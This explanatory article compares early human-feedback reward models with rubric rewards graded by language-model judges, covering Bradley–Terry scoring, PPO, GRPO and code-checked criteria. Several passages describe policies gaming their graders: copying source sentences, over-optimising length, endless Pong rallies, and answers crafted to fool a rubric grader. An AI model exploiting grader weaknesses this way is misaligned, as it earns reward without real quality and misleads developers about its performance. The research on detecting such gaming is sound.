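# How rubric rewards graded by reasoning models differ from early human-feedback training

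## How did early human-feedback training turn comparisons into a reward?

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) tunes a language model towards answers that people prefer. In reinforcement learning, a model writes an answer, a scoring procedure returns a number (the reward), and an algorithm adjusts the model so that high-scoring answers become more probable. The reward is easy to define for chess or arithmetic, but no simple program can compute one for a summary, a piece of advice or a short story. From about 2019 to 2023, developers used people's choices between answers to produce rewards for these tasks. Since 2025, many of them have turned to rubrics, which are lists of weighted criteria written for a single prompt that a language model uses to grade answers. How each method produces its reward affects which weaknesses of the older one should reappear in the newer one.

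Early human-feedback training began with simulated robots and Atari games. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) trained agents that had no access to the true score. A person watched two clips, each one or two seconds long, and picked the better one. With 900 of these choices, gathered in under an hour, the researchers taught a simulated robot to do backflips, a behaviour that would have been hard to specify by hand. Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019) applied the method to text in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*. Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) then established the sequence of steps that later teams followed, in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*.

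### From two answers to one choice

The model being trained is called the policy. Developers usually started with a policy that could already do the task passably, often because they had fine-tuned it on examples written by people. They sampled two answers to a prompt and asked a rater which was better. This pairwise comparison records a holistic judgement, meaning one overall verdict without marks for separate qualities.

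Christiano and colleagues found that people gave consistent comparisons much more easily than consistent absolute scores. Ziegler and colleagues had tried ratings from 1 to 10 in an earlier version of their system. Problems included good raters using the scale differently from one another and raters shifting their standards as the policy's answers changed. The team therefore showed each rater four answers and asked for the best one, which also let raters compare more answers for each prompt they read. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), the paper that introduced OpenAI's InstructGPT models, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues had raters rank between four and nine answers. A ranking of four yields 6 pairs and a ranking of nine yields 36.

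The instructions to raters ranged from a phrase to a detailed guide. Christiano and colleagues told contractors to pick the clip in which "better things happen", and added a short guide for each task. For the hopping robot, movement to the right came first and height broke ties. Ziegler and colleagues, for one of their style tasks, asked for the most positive and happy continuation of a passage. Stiennon and colleagues gave their raters six dimensions of a good summary in rough order of importance (essence, clarity, accuracy, purpose, concision, style), but warned that "none of these dimensions are simple yes/no matters" and gave no fixed rule for trading one against another. Raters were meant to learn how to make those trade-offs through practice and feedback.

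General-purpose assistants made the instructions harder to write. Ouyang and colleagues hired about 40 contractors and prioritized helpfulness to the user when collecting training data, but truthfulness and harmlessness in the final evaluations. In Anthropic's *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022), Bai, Jones and colleagues largely let crowdworkers decide what "helpful" and "harmful" meant. They told the crowdworkers that lying isn't helpful but did not expect much fact-checking, and they noticed that raters often preferred answers containing dead web links.

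The training data kept only which response the rater preferred, however long the rater's guidance was. Stiennon and colleagues had raters mark their confidence on a nine-point scale, and Bai and colleagues collected the strength of each preference, but neither team's training objective used that information. Bai and colleagues dropped the comparisons with the weakest preferences and weighted the rest equally.

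### From choices to a score

Training a policy requires scoring far more answers than people can judge. The main runs of Stiennon and colleagues used a million training episodes, each producing a summary that needed a score, but had fewer than 65,000 human comparisons. A second network, the reward model, therefore scored the answers in place of human raters. Developers typically built it from a language model by replacing the layer that predicts the next word with one that outputs a single number. It took the prompt and answer as input and produced that number without writing out any reasoning.

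To fit such a network to choices, researchers needed a rule connecting scores with preferences. They took it from the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons published in 1952. Every answer gets a score r, and the chance that a rater picks answer A over answer B depends only on the gap between their scores:

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(rA − rB)))

Equal scores give each answer a 50% chance of being preferred, while a gap of 1 gives the higher-scored answer a 73% chance and a gap of 3 gives it 95%. Christiano and colleagues pointed out that chess ratings work the same way, since the difference between two players' Elo ratings estimates the probability that one beats the other. Ziegler and colleagues extended the formula to choices among four answers, where the probability of picking an answer is exp(r) for that answer divided by the sum of exp(r) over all four. With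 two answers, this reduces to the formula above.

Fitting then works by penalising surprise. For each comparison the loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the reward model gave to the rater's actual choice, and training adjusts the network to make the total loss small. Suppose that 70% of raters prefer A to B. If the reward model gives A a probability p, the average loss is −0.7 ln p − 0.3 ln(1 − p), which is smallest at p = 0.7. Putting 0.7 into the Bradley–Terry formula and solving for the gap gives

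rA − rB = ln(0.7 / 0.3) ≈ 0.85

or about 147 Elo points. The two scores could be 0.85 and 0, or 10.85 and 10, since the data fix only the difference. Developers chose the zero point by convention. Stiennon and colleagues, for instance, shifted the scale so that the human-written reference summaries averaged zero.

Only the 0.85 remains of the raters' opinions, with no record of why they preferred A. A may have been more accurate or merely more polite. The 30% who chose B may have had poor taste, or caught an error that everyone else missed. Stiennon and colleagues printed a real example, chosen to show a hard trade-off, in which raters compared two summaries of a Reddit post about anxiety over shopping for a wedding dress. One summary conveyed more of the post but misstated what the writer was having doubts about, while the other was entirely accurate but missed the gist. Four raters chose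 the fuller summary and three chose the accurate one. Under Bradley–Terry, that split corresponds to a gap of ln(4/3), or about 0.29, and a four-to-three split over tone would have produced the same gap.

Stiennon and colleagues and Ouyang and colleagues generally paid for only one rater per comparison, so that the same budget covered more comparisons. The reward model therefore usually saw a single choice for each pair, not how a group of raters split. To learn a 70% preference, it had to generalise from individual wins and losses across similar pairs. It could do this quite well. When Bai and colleagues compared predicted probabilities with held-out choices, a reward model trained only on helpfulness data was very well calibrated, and one trained on a mixture of helpfulness and harmlessness data was slightly underconfident.

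Good calibration means that the network predicted what raters would choose, including choices they made out of habit. When Ziegler and colleagues trained models to summarise text, they told raters to penalise inaccuracy but said nothing about copying. After training on 60,000 human labels, their policy for news articles copied whole sentences from the source 98% of the time, and raters still preferred its summaries to the human-written ones for 84% of articles. The researchers suspected that some raters were checking for copied text as a quick test of accuracy. If so, the reward model had learned to reward copying as well as accuracy.

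The scale of these systems grew quickly over five years:

| Work | Domain | Reward model | Human judgements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Christiano and colleagues, 2017 | Simulated robots, Atari games | For the robots, two layers of 64 units | 700 per robot task, 5,500 per game |
| Ziegler and colleagues, 2019 | Story continuation, summaries | 774 million parameters | From 5,000 (style) to 60,000 (summaries), each a choice among four |
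| Stiennon and colleagues, 2020 | Summaries of Reddit posts | 1.3 and 6.7 billion | 64,832 pairs |
| Ouyang and colleagues, 2022 | General instructions | 6 billion | Rankings of 4 to 9 answers for about 33,000 prompts |
| Bai and colleagues, 2022 | General dialogue | Seven sizes, 13 million to 52 billion | About 118,000 pairs on helpfulness, 44,000 on harmlessness |

A reward model could be much smaller than the policy it trained. Ouyang and colleagues used their 6-billion-parameter reward model even for a 175-billion-parameter policy, because this saved computation and training a reward model at the full size could be unstable.

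### From a score to a trained policy

In the last step, the policy wrote answers to new prompts, the reward model scored each finished answer, and a reinforcement-learning algorithm shifted the policy towards answers that scored well. All four language-model papers used proximal policy optimization (PPO), which limits how much a single update can change the policy.

Left to itself, this process runs off the map. A reward model has seen only a narrow range of text, and its scores for anything outside that range may be meaningless. Developers therefore charged the policy for moving away from where it started. With x for the prompt, y for the answer, π for the policy in training and π₀ for the starting policy, the full reward was

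R(x, y) = r(x, y) − β ln[π(y|x) / π₀(y|x)]

The logarithm grows as the trained policy makes an answer more probable than the starting policy did. Averaged over the trained policy's own answers, it equals the KL divergence between the two policies, which measures how far training has moved the policy in nats, the unit of natural logarithms. The coefficient β sets how many points are subtracted from the reward per nat. Stiennon and colleagues used β = 0.05, and their larger policy ended 14 nats from its start. The penalty therefore averaged 0.7 points per answer, roughly the score gap that corresponds to a two-to-one split among raters.

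The penalty was meant to keep the policy from collapsing onto a single kind of answer and to keep its answers close to those on which the reward model had been trained. In Ziegler and colleagues' style tasks, raters judged only style, so the penalty also had to keep the text coherent and on topic. When the team trained a policy without the penalty, using an automatic sentiment classifier as the reward, it produced strings of repeated adverbs instead of a story.

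Even with the penalty, enough optimisation turns a 70–30 split among raters into a policy that nearly always gives the majority's answer. Ziegler and colleagues gave an exact formula for the policy that maximises the penalised reward. It multiplies each answer's starting probability by exp(r/β) and rescales the results to sum to one. With the reward gap of 0.85 from the earlier example and β = 0.05, the odds of A against B rise by a factor of exp(17), or more than 20 million. Real training runs move towards this optimum but stop well short of it.

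Developers disagreed about how strong the penalty needed to be. For their style tasks, Ziegler and colleagues adjusted β during training to hold the policy 6 or 10 nats from the original model. Bai and colleagues set β at 0.001 and said the penalty might not be needed at all. They relied more on fresh data. About once a week, they had crowdworkers compare answers from their newest policies, then retrained both the reward models and the policies. Christiano and colleagues had already seen training go wrong without fresh data. When they gathered all their comparisons at the start, an agent playing Pong sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score, which led to endless rallies.

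### The limits, and a criticism from 2024

The method worked well enough to spread. Raters preferred the answers of a 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT model to those of GPT-3, which was over a hundred times larger. But the method had three well-known limits. Raters often disagreed, and the reward model reduced their disagreement to one number. With prolonged training, the reward model's score could keep rising while answer quality fell, which is known as over-optimisation. Training also tended to favour longer answers, and *Lecture 9* of Lambert's course on RLHF describes length as the surface feature that is easiest to over-optimise.

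In August 2024 Andrej Karpathy, an AI researcher who had left OpenAI earlier that year, called the reward model "just a vibe check" in a post that Simon Willison excerpted on his weblog. He argued that it gives high scores to the kind of answer that raters statistically seem to like, which is a proxy for solving the problem, and that developers cannot optimise against it for long before the policy learns to exploit it. The Decoder's *AI researcher says that ChatGPT's "secret ingredient" may be holding back LLM* reported his comparison with AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, which learned by playing itself and maximising wins. If DeepMind had used RLHF, people would have compared about 100,000 pairs of board positions, and the program would have learned to reach positions that look good to people, whether or not they win games.

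The comparison with Go is a little unfair to the early teams, who used human choices because their tasks had no rule like the one that settles who won a game of Go. Karpathy conceded the difficulty, asking how anyone could give an objective reward for summarising an article or telling a joke, and judged it possible in principle but not trivial. In 2019, Ziegler and colleagues had suggested asking raters to describe what was wrong with a summary instead of asking which summary was better, because two people who disagree about a summary's worst fault may still accept that each has found a real one. Rubric rewards use that idea to answer Karpathy's objection. They replace the overall impression with stated criteria, in the hope that a policy can train against them for longer before the score becomes meaningless.

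## How does a reasoning model turn a rubric into a reward?

With a rubric, a grader considers narrow questions about one answer at a time instead of deciding which answer is better. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (Chen, Han and colleagues, 2026) traces the idea to educational testing and sorts rubrics by how finely they divide quality. At the finest level, each criterion is a single statement that the grader marks as met or not met. Most rubric rewards work at this level and use a language model, called the judge, as the grader.

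Parts of this design predate 2025. Anthropic's Constitutional AI (2022) had a language model compare answers against written principles, but used the same principles for every prompt. OpenAI's rule-based rewards (2024) divided safety policies into small yes/no statements for a model to check. OpenAI's deliberative alignment (2024) used a reasoning model to grade answers during safety training. In 2025, researchers extended these ideas to open-ended tasks in general, with separate criteria for each of tens of thousands of prompts.

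### Who writes the criteria

Experts can write the criteria. For HealthBench, an OpenAI benchmark of 5,000 health conversations, clinicians wrote about 48,000. Expert writing on that scale is slow and expensive, so a model usually writes the criteria for training sets, often with a good answer to work from. In *Rubrics as Rewards*, Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025) used this method for about 20,000 medical and 20,000 science questions. They gave OpenAI's GPT-4o or o3-mini each question with a reference answer and asked for 7 to 20 criteria, each clear enough for a non-expert to check. The models wrote an average of 7.5 per question. They gave each criterion a weight and labelled it "essential", "important", "optional" or, for common mistakes, "pitfall".

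One medical question asks how much sodium bicarbonate a man with severe acidosis should receive in the first four hours. The standard formula gives 780 milliequivalents, but the reference answer recommends starting with about 150. Two of the rubric's seven criteria, applying the formula and recommending about 150, carry the top weight of 5. The reference answer thus determines what counts as correct, so a mistake in it would affect the reward of every answer graded with that rubric.

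Mistakes in a question can also carry over into its rubric. One chemistry question asks how "immulcifiers", apparently a garbled form of "emulsifiers", affect solubility, and its rubric gives 4 points for explaining what immulcifiers do. Pitfalls are easy to word inconsistently, too. An answer meets the pitfall in the bicarbonate rubric by committing a fault (not mentioning the risks of overcorrection), but meets the one in the chemistry rubric by avoiding a fault. Both have a weight of −1, so no single rule about signs handles both correctly. In a later test, the trained policy scored 37.2% on HealthBench with or without the pitfalls. Gunjal and colleagues suspect that models are poor at anticipating the mistakes that matter, and inconsistent wording may have contributed.

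*Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models* (2025) describes another way to write criteria, starting from imperfect answers. The researchers took 130,000 instructions from real conversations with chatbots and had four small models answer each one. A larger model then listed the ways an answer could fail, turned them into yes/no questions and gave each question a weight from 0 to 100. Policies trained on these checklists followed instructions better than policies trained on checklists that the model wrote from the instruction alone.

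Whether an expert or a model writes the rubric may matter less than whether the model has reference answers to work from. Gunjal and colleagues trained policies on 3,500 HealthBench prompts and tested them on 1,000 others. The policy trained with clinicians' criteria scored 34.8%. Policies trained with model-written criteria scored 35.9% when the model writing them had reference answers and 32.0% when it did not.

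### From verdicts to a number

In the simplest arrangement, the judge receives the prompt, the answer and one criterion, and returns "met" or "not met". It repeats this for every criterion. *Baichuan-M3* (2026), which describes a medical model, uses this form. Additive aggregation then combines the verdicts. If criterion j has weight wⱼ, and cⱼ is 1 when the answer meets it and 0 otherwise, the reward is

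r = (w₁c₁ + w₂c₂ + … + wₖcₖ) / (w₁ + w₂ + … + wₖ)

If all the weights are positive, the reward ranges from 0 to 1. If some are negative, *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) gives the usual adjustment, which is to divide by the sum of the positive weights only and limit the result to the range 0 to 1.

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* includes a real prompt that reads "My baby has a fever." An invented rubric for it shows how the sum behaves:

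| Criterion | Weight | Answer A | Answer B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Says to seek care now | 5 | Met | Not met |
| Explains how to take the temperature | 2 | Not met | Met |
| Lists signs of dehydration | 2 | Not met | Met |
| Warns against giving aspirin | 2 | Not met | Met |
| Uses a calm tone | 1 | Met | Met |
| **Reward** | | **6/12** | **7/12** |

Answer B wins even though it omits the most important advice, because the other four criteria together outweigh the first. Raising the first criterion's weight from 5 to 7 would put A ahead, 8/14 to 7/14. Whoever sets the weights therefore has to foresee such trade-offs, which Stiennon and colleagues left to their raters' judgment.

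Unlike a pairwise comparison, the rubric records why B won. A developer alarmed by that result can look up the five verdicts and see the missing advice, but none of this detail reaches the policy. The five criteria allow 32 patterns of verdicts but only 13 different rewards, and an answer that met only the three criteria worth 2 points each would score 6/12, the same as A. *Rubric-Grounded RL* (2026) makes the general point that the algorithm still trains on a single number, even though separate measurements went into it.

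Judging each criterion separately also limits the effect of a wrong verdict to that criterion's share of the reward. An error on tone moves the reward by 1/12, and an error on seeking care moves it by 5/12. When errors on different criteria are independent, they partly cancel in the sum, which *Rubric-Grounded RL* gives as a reason to prefer many small verdicts to one large one. Errors shared across criteria do not cancel, so a judge that is too generous to confident prose could be too generous on all five.

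Systems differ in how the judge marks a criterion. In the checklist study, the judge scored each criterion 25 times on a scale from 0 to 100, and the researchers averaged the scores. A short program also checked some of the criteria. Other systems use the judge's probability that the answer meets the criterion. *How Reward Gain Imbalance Shapes Ranking* (2026) found that this probability is often close to a yes or no, because confident judges give values near 0 or 1.

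### One score for the whole list

The judge can also see the entire rubric and give one rating, instead of a verdict on each criterion to be added up. Gunjal and colleagues call this implicit aggregation. Their judge saw the prompt, the answer and all the criteria, and returned a whole number from 1 to 10, which they rescaled to between 0 and 1. Such a rating is in effect a holistic judgement, with the criteria serving as reminders. Nobody has to choose exact weights, and the judge can treat the first criterion of the fever rubric as decisive. But it doesn't have to, and without separate verdicts nobody can check whether it did.

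This method has nevertheless done better than the sum in direct comparisons. It gave Gunjal and colleagues their best results overall. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* ran a stricter test, training 4-billion-parameter policies on identical medical criteria and changing only how the judge's marks became a reward. On HealthBench's criteria for each conversation, the whole-list policy scored 34.9 and the additive policy 32.1. On a separate set of criteria that reflect a consensus among physicians, they scored 36.7 and 26.0. The untrained model had scored 54.1 on the consensus criteria, so training lowered both scores, the additive policy's by much more. The researchers attribute the additive policy's weaker results to the sum, in which meeting easy criteria can offset missing a critical one.

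In *Think-with-Rubrics* (2026), the judge reads the whole list once and returns a separate "met" or "not met" for each criterion, and a formula then adds up the verdicts. *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (2026) found that checking several criteria at once is more efficient but less accurate than checking them one at a time.

### From rewards to updates

Most rubric systems train the policy with group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a method that *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced for mathematics. PPO, the algorithm in the early language-model work, normally trains an extra network, often as large as the policy, to predict how much reward to expect. GRPO does without it. The policy writes several answers to the same prompt, and their average reward serves as the expectation. Each answer then receives an advantage:

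advantage = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation

Suppose the policy writes four answers about the feverish baby: A and B from the table, C with a reward of 3/12 and D with 9/12. The mean is 6.25/12 and the standard deviation about 2.17/12, which gives these advantages:

| Answer | Reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|
| A | 6/12 | −0.12 |
| B | 7/12 | 0.35 |
| C | 3/12 | −1.50 |
| D | 9/12 | 1.27 |

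Every token (a word or part of a word) in an answer gets that answer's advantage. The update makes the tokens of B and D more probable and those of A and C less probable, within a limit on the size of each step. A's sentence about seeking care becomes slightly less probable along with the rest of A, because the algorithm cannot credit that sentence separately.

The update from the whole group still pushes the policy towards advising the reader to seek care. D must contain that advice, because the other criteria add up to only 7, and C cannot contain it. The strongest push up, on D, and the strongest push down, on C, therefore both favour the advice. But what the policy learns from a rubric depends partly on which answers it produces. If it had written only A and B, their advantages would have been −1 and 1, and the update would have pushed the policy away from the advice.

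In that two-answer case, dividing by the standard deviation makes a gap of one point in twelve count as much as a larger gap would. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) notes that the division gives extra influence to questions that the policy gets nearly always right or nearly always wrong. Motwani, Krishnan and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Curriculum RL*, use a variant that only subtracts the mean, which would give A and B about −0.04 and 0.04 if they were the only two answers. They also bring back pairwise comparison, but their judge compares two answers on one criterion at a time. An answer's reward on that criterion is the share of its comparisons that it wins.

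With the division in place, only the relative spacing of the rewards within a group matters. Adding a constant to all four, or not dividing them by 12, would leave the advantages unchanged. Bradley–Terry scores likewise had no fixed zero point. If all the answers in a group earn the same reward, GRPO can't use the differences between them to train the model. This happens often when the reward is coarse. When *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* merged each rubric into a single all-or-nothing criterion, all the answers within a group received the same reward in about two-thirds of the groups. A rubric with several criteria gives partial credit, which helps most early in training, when few answers are good.

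The penalty for moving away from the starting policy has become less common. *DeepSeekMath* kept it but put it in the training objective instead of the reward. The main runs in *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* had no such penalty.

### What a reasoning judge does

A judge can do everything described so far without reasoning. Gunjal and colleagues told their judge, GPT-4o-mini, to begin its response with the rating, so it wrote no analysis first. A reasoning judge writes out its reasoning before giving a verdict. For example, the criterion might be "says to seek care now", while an answer about the fever says to call a doctor if the temperature stays high for three days. A reasoning judge can compare the two, note the delay, and mark the criterion as not met.

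*Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) describes how to build small judges of this kind. Its judges rated whole answers from 0 to 9 under general rules, without a rubric for each prompt, but the mechanism is the same. A larger reasoning model, gpt-oss-120b, first graded a large set of answers. Smaller Qwen3 models then learned to reproduce both its reasoning and its scores. Next, in a round of reinforcement learning, each judge received a reward of 1 minus the squared error divided by 81, so a score two points away from the larger model's still received 0.95. This round mainly reduced malformed output, from between 5% and 10% of cases to under 1%.

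To grade a policy's answers with these judges, Liu and colleagues averaged the possible scores, weighted by the judge's probability for each, instead of using the single score the judge printed. This lets the reward separate two answers that would both have received a 7. On a fixed set of answers, reasoning generally brought untuned judges closer to the larger model's scores. Fine-tuning made the gap between reasoning and non-reasoning judges much smaller, but the policies trained with the two kinds of judge differed sharply.

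*Judging the Judges* (2026) found that changing the judge changes the trained policy even when the rubric stays the same, yet most rubric studies use a single judge and treat the choice as an implementation detail.

### What grading costs

Every answer the policy samples needs a grade. The standard run in *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* sampled 8 answers to each of 64 prompts per step for 300 steps, or 153,600 answers in total. With 7.5 criteria per rubric, the average for Gunjal and colleagues' rubrics, grading each criterion separately would take more than 1.1 million verdicts. An early reward model would have produced one number per answer.

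Reasoning multiplies the compute needed for each verdict. Liu and colleagues used 32 A100 processors to train a policy and another 32 to run the judge, for about 120 hours in a full-length run. Their judges gave one score per answer, so separate verdicts on each criterion would have needed more compute. Even without long reasoning, grading can take far longer than training. In the checklist study, grading answers took roughly four days on eight H100 processors, and training each policy on the results then took about three hours. Cutting the number of scores per criterion from 25 to 5 reduced the grading time from 92 hours to 40, but made gains on difficult instructions less consistent.

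To save time, the *Baichuan-M3* team starts grading each answer as soon as the policy finishes it. They also put the conversation before the criterion in the judge's prompt, so the judge can process the conversation once and reuse that computation for each criterion.

Xie, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Small Language Models as Judges for Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, used a judge that generates no text. They attached a small classifier to the internal activations of a 1.7-billion-parameter model and trained it to predict whether GPT-4o would mark a criterion as met. In one training run, this judge used 2.33 hours of computing time, while an 8-billion-parameter judge that wrote out its verdicts used 24.98. The policy trained with the smaller judge scored 0.643 on the science rubrics, up from 0.232 before training, while the policy trained with the larger judge scored 0.594.

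Like the reward models of 2020, Xie and colleagues' judge is a language model with a small output layer and no written reasoning. The main difference is that it receives a criterion along with the answer and predicts a verdict on that criterion. A judge can therefore grade each criterion separately, and leave a record of the verdicts, without reasoning. A more accurate judge did not always train a better policy. An 8-billion-parameter version of the classifier agreed with GPT-4o more often, but the policy it trained scored only 0.506, possibly because the classifier gave so many extreme scores that the answers in a group were hard to tell apart.

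### Do rubrics train better policies?

Gunjal and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B, a 7-billion-parameter model, using GRPO with 16 answers per prompt. For comparison, they trained another policy on direct Likert scores, which the same judge gave each answer on a scale of 1 to 10 without a rubric. Compared with that policy, the one trained on the whole-list rubric score showed relative gains of up to 31% on HealthBench and 7% on GPQA-Diamond, a multiple-choice test of graduate-level science. A policy trained with the same four generic criteria for every prompt did worse than policies trained with criteria written for each prompt.

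The direct Likert baseline shows that a judge with a rubric trains a better policy than the same judge left to its own devices. But the rubrics contained information from reference answers, which that baseline lacked. A second baseline, in which the judge compared each answer with the reference, came much closer. The smaller HealthBench experiment separates the two ingredients:

| | No rubric | Rubric |
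|---|---|---|
| No reference answer | 23.9% | 32.0% |
| Reference answer | 31.7% | 35.9% |

Either ingredient alone added about 8 points, and the two together added 12. Gunjal and colleagues describe even their weakest rubric method as significantly better than the reference baseline, which is hard to reconcile with its lead of 0.3 points. GPT-4o-mini graded both the training answers and the HealthBench results, so part of the gain on HealthBench may reflect quirks in how that model grades. This is less of a concern for GPQA-Diamond, which has an answer key. None of the baselines was a reward model trained on human comparisons, so the experiments cannot show whether rubrics improve on the older method.

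The checklist study included reward models among its graders. It sampled two answers to each instruction from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and had different graders pick the better one. It then trained a policy on each grader's choices with direct preference optimization (DPO), which makes chosen answers more probable relative to rejected ones without a reinforcement-learning loop. Two graders were publicly available reward models, Skywork (27 billion parameters) and ArmoRM (8 billion). Another was the checklist method's 72-billion-parameter judge, used without a checklist.

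| Benchmark | Before training | Judge without checklist | ArmoRM | Skywork | Checklist |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IFEval | 77.3 | 75.2 | 76.0 | 76.0 | **78.6** |
| InFoBench | 78.1 | 76.1 | 83.5 | 82.0 | **84.1** |
| FollowBench (all constraints met) | 71.4 | 70.3 | 70.4 | 69.5 | **75.3** |
| Arena-Hard | 51.3 | 51.0 | 50.8 | **55.1** | 54.6 |
| AlpacaEval | 33.5 | 28.8 | 37.6 | **44.8** | 36.2 |

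Only the checklist improved the policy on all five benchmarks. The first three test explicit constraints, such as a required format, which are easy to turn into criteria, and checklists were better for following these detailed instructions. Arena-Hard and AlpacaEval use more general requests, and the Skywork reward model was better at producing answers that graders liked overall, narrowly on Arena-Hard and by a wide margin on AlpacaEval. The study's title is therefore broader than its results support.

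The judge without a checklist is the most informative baseline, because it used the same model and the same number of scores per judgement as the checklist method. Training with it made the policy slightly worse on every benchmark, so the checklist method's gains did not come just from having a large judge. Programs that checked some criteria contributed a little, and without them the FollowBench score was 73.8.

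The reward-model baselines are harder to interpret. Both models were much smaller than the judge, and the researchers used them without further training, whereas early teams trained reward models on comparisons of their own policies' answers. DPO also reduced every checklist to a choice between two answers and trained on a fixed set of pairs. The policy therefore could not learn to exploit a grader's weaknesses over a long run, so the study does not show which kind of reward holds up longer under optimisation.

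### The two methods side by side

| | Early human-feedback training | Rubric reward |
|---|---|---|
| Question | Which of these answers is better? | Does this answer meet this criterion? |
| Who answers | A paid rater; a reward model then imitates the raters | A language model, using criteria from experts or another model |
| Record kept | The preferred answer, sometimes with a strength of preference | A verdict on each criterion, or one rating for the whole list |
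| What a developer can inspect | Raters' choices and the reward model's scores, but no reasons | Criteria, weights and any separate verdicts; with a reasoning judge, its written reasoning |
| Cost of each label | A rater's time to read and compare the answers; scoring new answers is then cheap | Computing time for every new answer; Xie and colleagues paid about $2.43 for 3,766 GPT-4o verdicts, without long reasoning |

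## How much of a rubric can be checked instead of judged?

A program can check some criteria, such as an answer's word count, and an answer key can check others, such as the result of a calculation. Early human-feedback training made little use of such checks, although a short program could have caught the dead links in answers that Bai and colleagues' crowdworkers preferred. Raters who compared summaries could at least check each one against the original post. But the reward model trained on raters' choices had only the text and no tools, so it couldn't test whether a link worked.

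With a rubric, a developer can choose a different way to settle each criterion:

| What settles it | Example of a criterion | How grading works |
|---|---|---|
| Code | The text contains the word "dense" | A program searches for the word |
| A reference answer | The answer gives the time as 18:15 | A program or judge compares the stated time with the key |
| A source document | The answer names the main limitation of the method | A judge looks it up in a report that the policy never saw |
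| Opinion | The text has a logical flow | A judge decides |

Some parts of a rubric can be checked against code, reference answers or source documents. For programming tasks, the code is usually a set of tests that the policy's program must pass. Checking against a reference answer or document often still requires a language model, for example to recognise that "quarter past six in the evening" means 18:15. The model can get this wrong, but anyone with the same reference can show the mistake, whereas a verdict on logical flow has no reference to check it against.

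A rubric can consist of one such check. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), the standard method for mathematics and programming, gives a reward of 1 if the final answer matches the key or the program passes its tests, and 0 otherwise. Gunjal and colleagues show formally that this is a special case of a rubric reward. With a single criterion, the weighted sum becomes

r = w₁c₁ / w₁ = c₁

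where c₁ is 1 for an exact match and 0 for anything else. They set the weight to 1, but any positive weight cancels. The policy receives the same rewards as in RLVR, so training proceeds in the same way. A longer rubric departs from RLVR only as far as its extra criteria need a judge's opinion.

### Matching the grader to the criterion

In *VerIF*, Peng, Qi and colleagues (2025) measured the effect of using the wrong kind of grader for a criterion. Each grader had to pick the better answer from pairs in which the worse one broke either only "hard" constraints (length, format or a required keyword) or only "soft" ones (style or content).

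| Grader | Hard constraints | Soft constraints |
|---|---|---|
| Code only | 60.6% | 13.2% |
| Reasoning judge only (QwQ-32B) | 31.5% | 48.1% |
| Non-reasoning judge only (Qwen2.5-72B) | 19.7% | 45.3% |
| Code for hard, reasoning judge for soft | 61.3% | 48.1% |

Guessing would be right half the time, so the low figures presumably count ties as failures. The judges were worst at keywords and length, which require counting. Peng and colleagues then trained policies with the combined grader on 22,000 instructions, each with about six constraints. One policy's score on IFEval, a benchmark of constraints that code can check, rose from 68.4% to 84.5%. Training with only code or only a judge gave notably worse results.

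Newer judges have less trouble with format. In *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?*, GPT-5.4's accuracy in grading research reports, averaged across met and unmet criteria, was 95.1% for format and 86.4% for logic. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored about 95% on both. The researchers had first removed about 6% of the criteria as ambiguous or unverifiable, so these figures leave out matters of taste. *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards* (2025) kept some subjective criteria when it compared judges with human experts on research plans. Agreement was 78–84% on whether a plan addressed the requirements, but 50–66% on whether its execution was clear.

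### Robust rubric rewards

*Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses a similar division to grade answers to questions about images. For a checkable criterion, a language model only extracts the relevant value from the answer, and a program compares it with the target. The programs handle text, times, lists, positions in an image and mathematical expressions, so an answer of 2/3 can match a key that reads 4/6. A judge grades the remaining criteria as 0, 0.5 or 1. If an answer fails any essential criterion, its reward is 0.

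The researchers ruled out having a model decide whether an answer describes a scene correctly and output "true" for a program to confirm, because the program would only be checking the model's opinion. They also hid the targets from the extracting model so that it could not copy them. They hid the image from both the extractor and the judge, because a grader that can work out the right answer may give credit for it even when the policy never stated it.

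Yu and colleagues trained a 30-billion-parameter vision-language model on three datasets and averaged its scores over 15 benchmarks. The starting model scored 73.5. Ordinary RLVR raised this to 76.4, 76.4 and 77.4 on the three datasets, and the rubric method raised it to 77.7, 78.1 and 78.2. The rubric method also changed the criteria and the way scores combined, so we cannot credit the programs alone for its lead of 0.8 to 1.7 points over RLVR.

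An audit of the grader isolates the programs' effect more clearly. The researchers constructed 1,000 bad answers, 250 of each type, and measured how often the grader gave undeserved credit:

| Type of answer | Standard method | No program | Grader sees the target |
|---|---|---|---|
| No final answer | 11.5% | 15.1% | 15.7% |
| Off topic | 1.5% | 1.9% | 1.9% |
| Wrong but plausible | 5.6% | 7.1% | 7.5% |
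| Designed to fool the grader | 18.0% | 21.2% | 22.4% |

On ordinary answers, the grader was 95.0% accurate with the programs and 95.3% without them. A developer who tested the grader only on ordinary answers would have seen no reason to use them. The programs could still matter in training, because a policy that finds a way to earn undeserved credit will use it repeatedly. The researchers did not test this by training a policy without the programs.

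The programs also prevent errors only in the last step, the comparison. An exact comparison doesn't help if the model that extracts the value supplies one that the answer only hinted at. Answers designed to fool the grader earned undeserved credit on 21.4% of the checkable criteria, compared with 13.7% of those left to the judge.

### What share of criteria can code settle?

In the data Yu and colleagues used to train their grader, programs checked 61% of the 58,224 criteria, and 85% of the questions had at least one such criterion. These shares are probably near the high end for rubric training, since most of the questions had a known answer and the models writing the rubrics had a list of programs to use.

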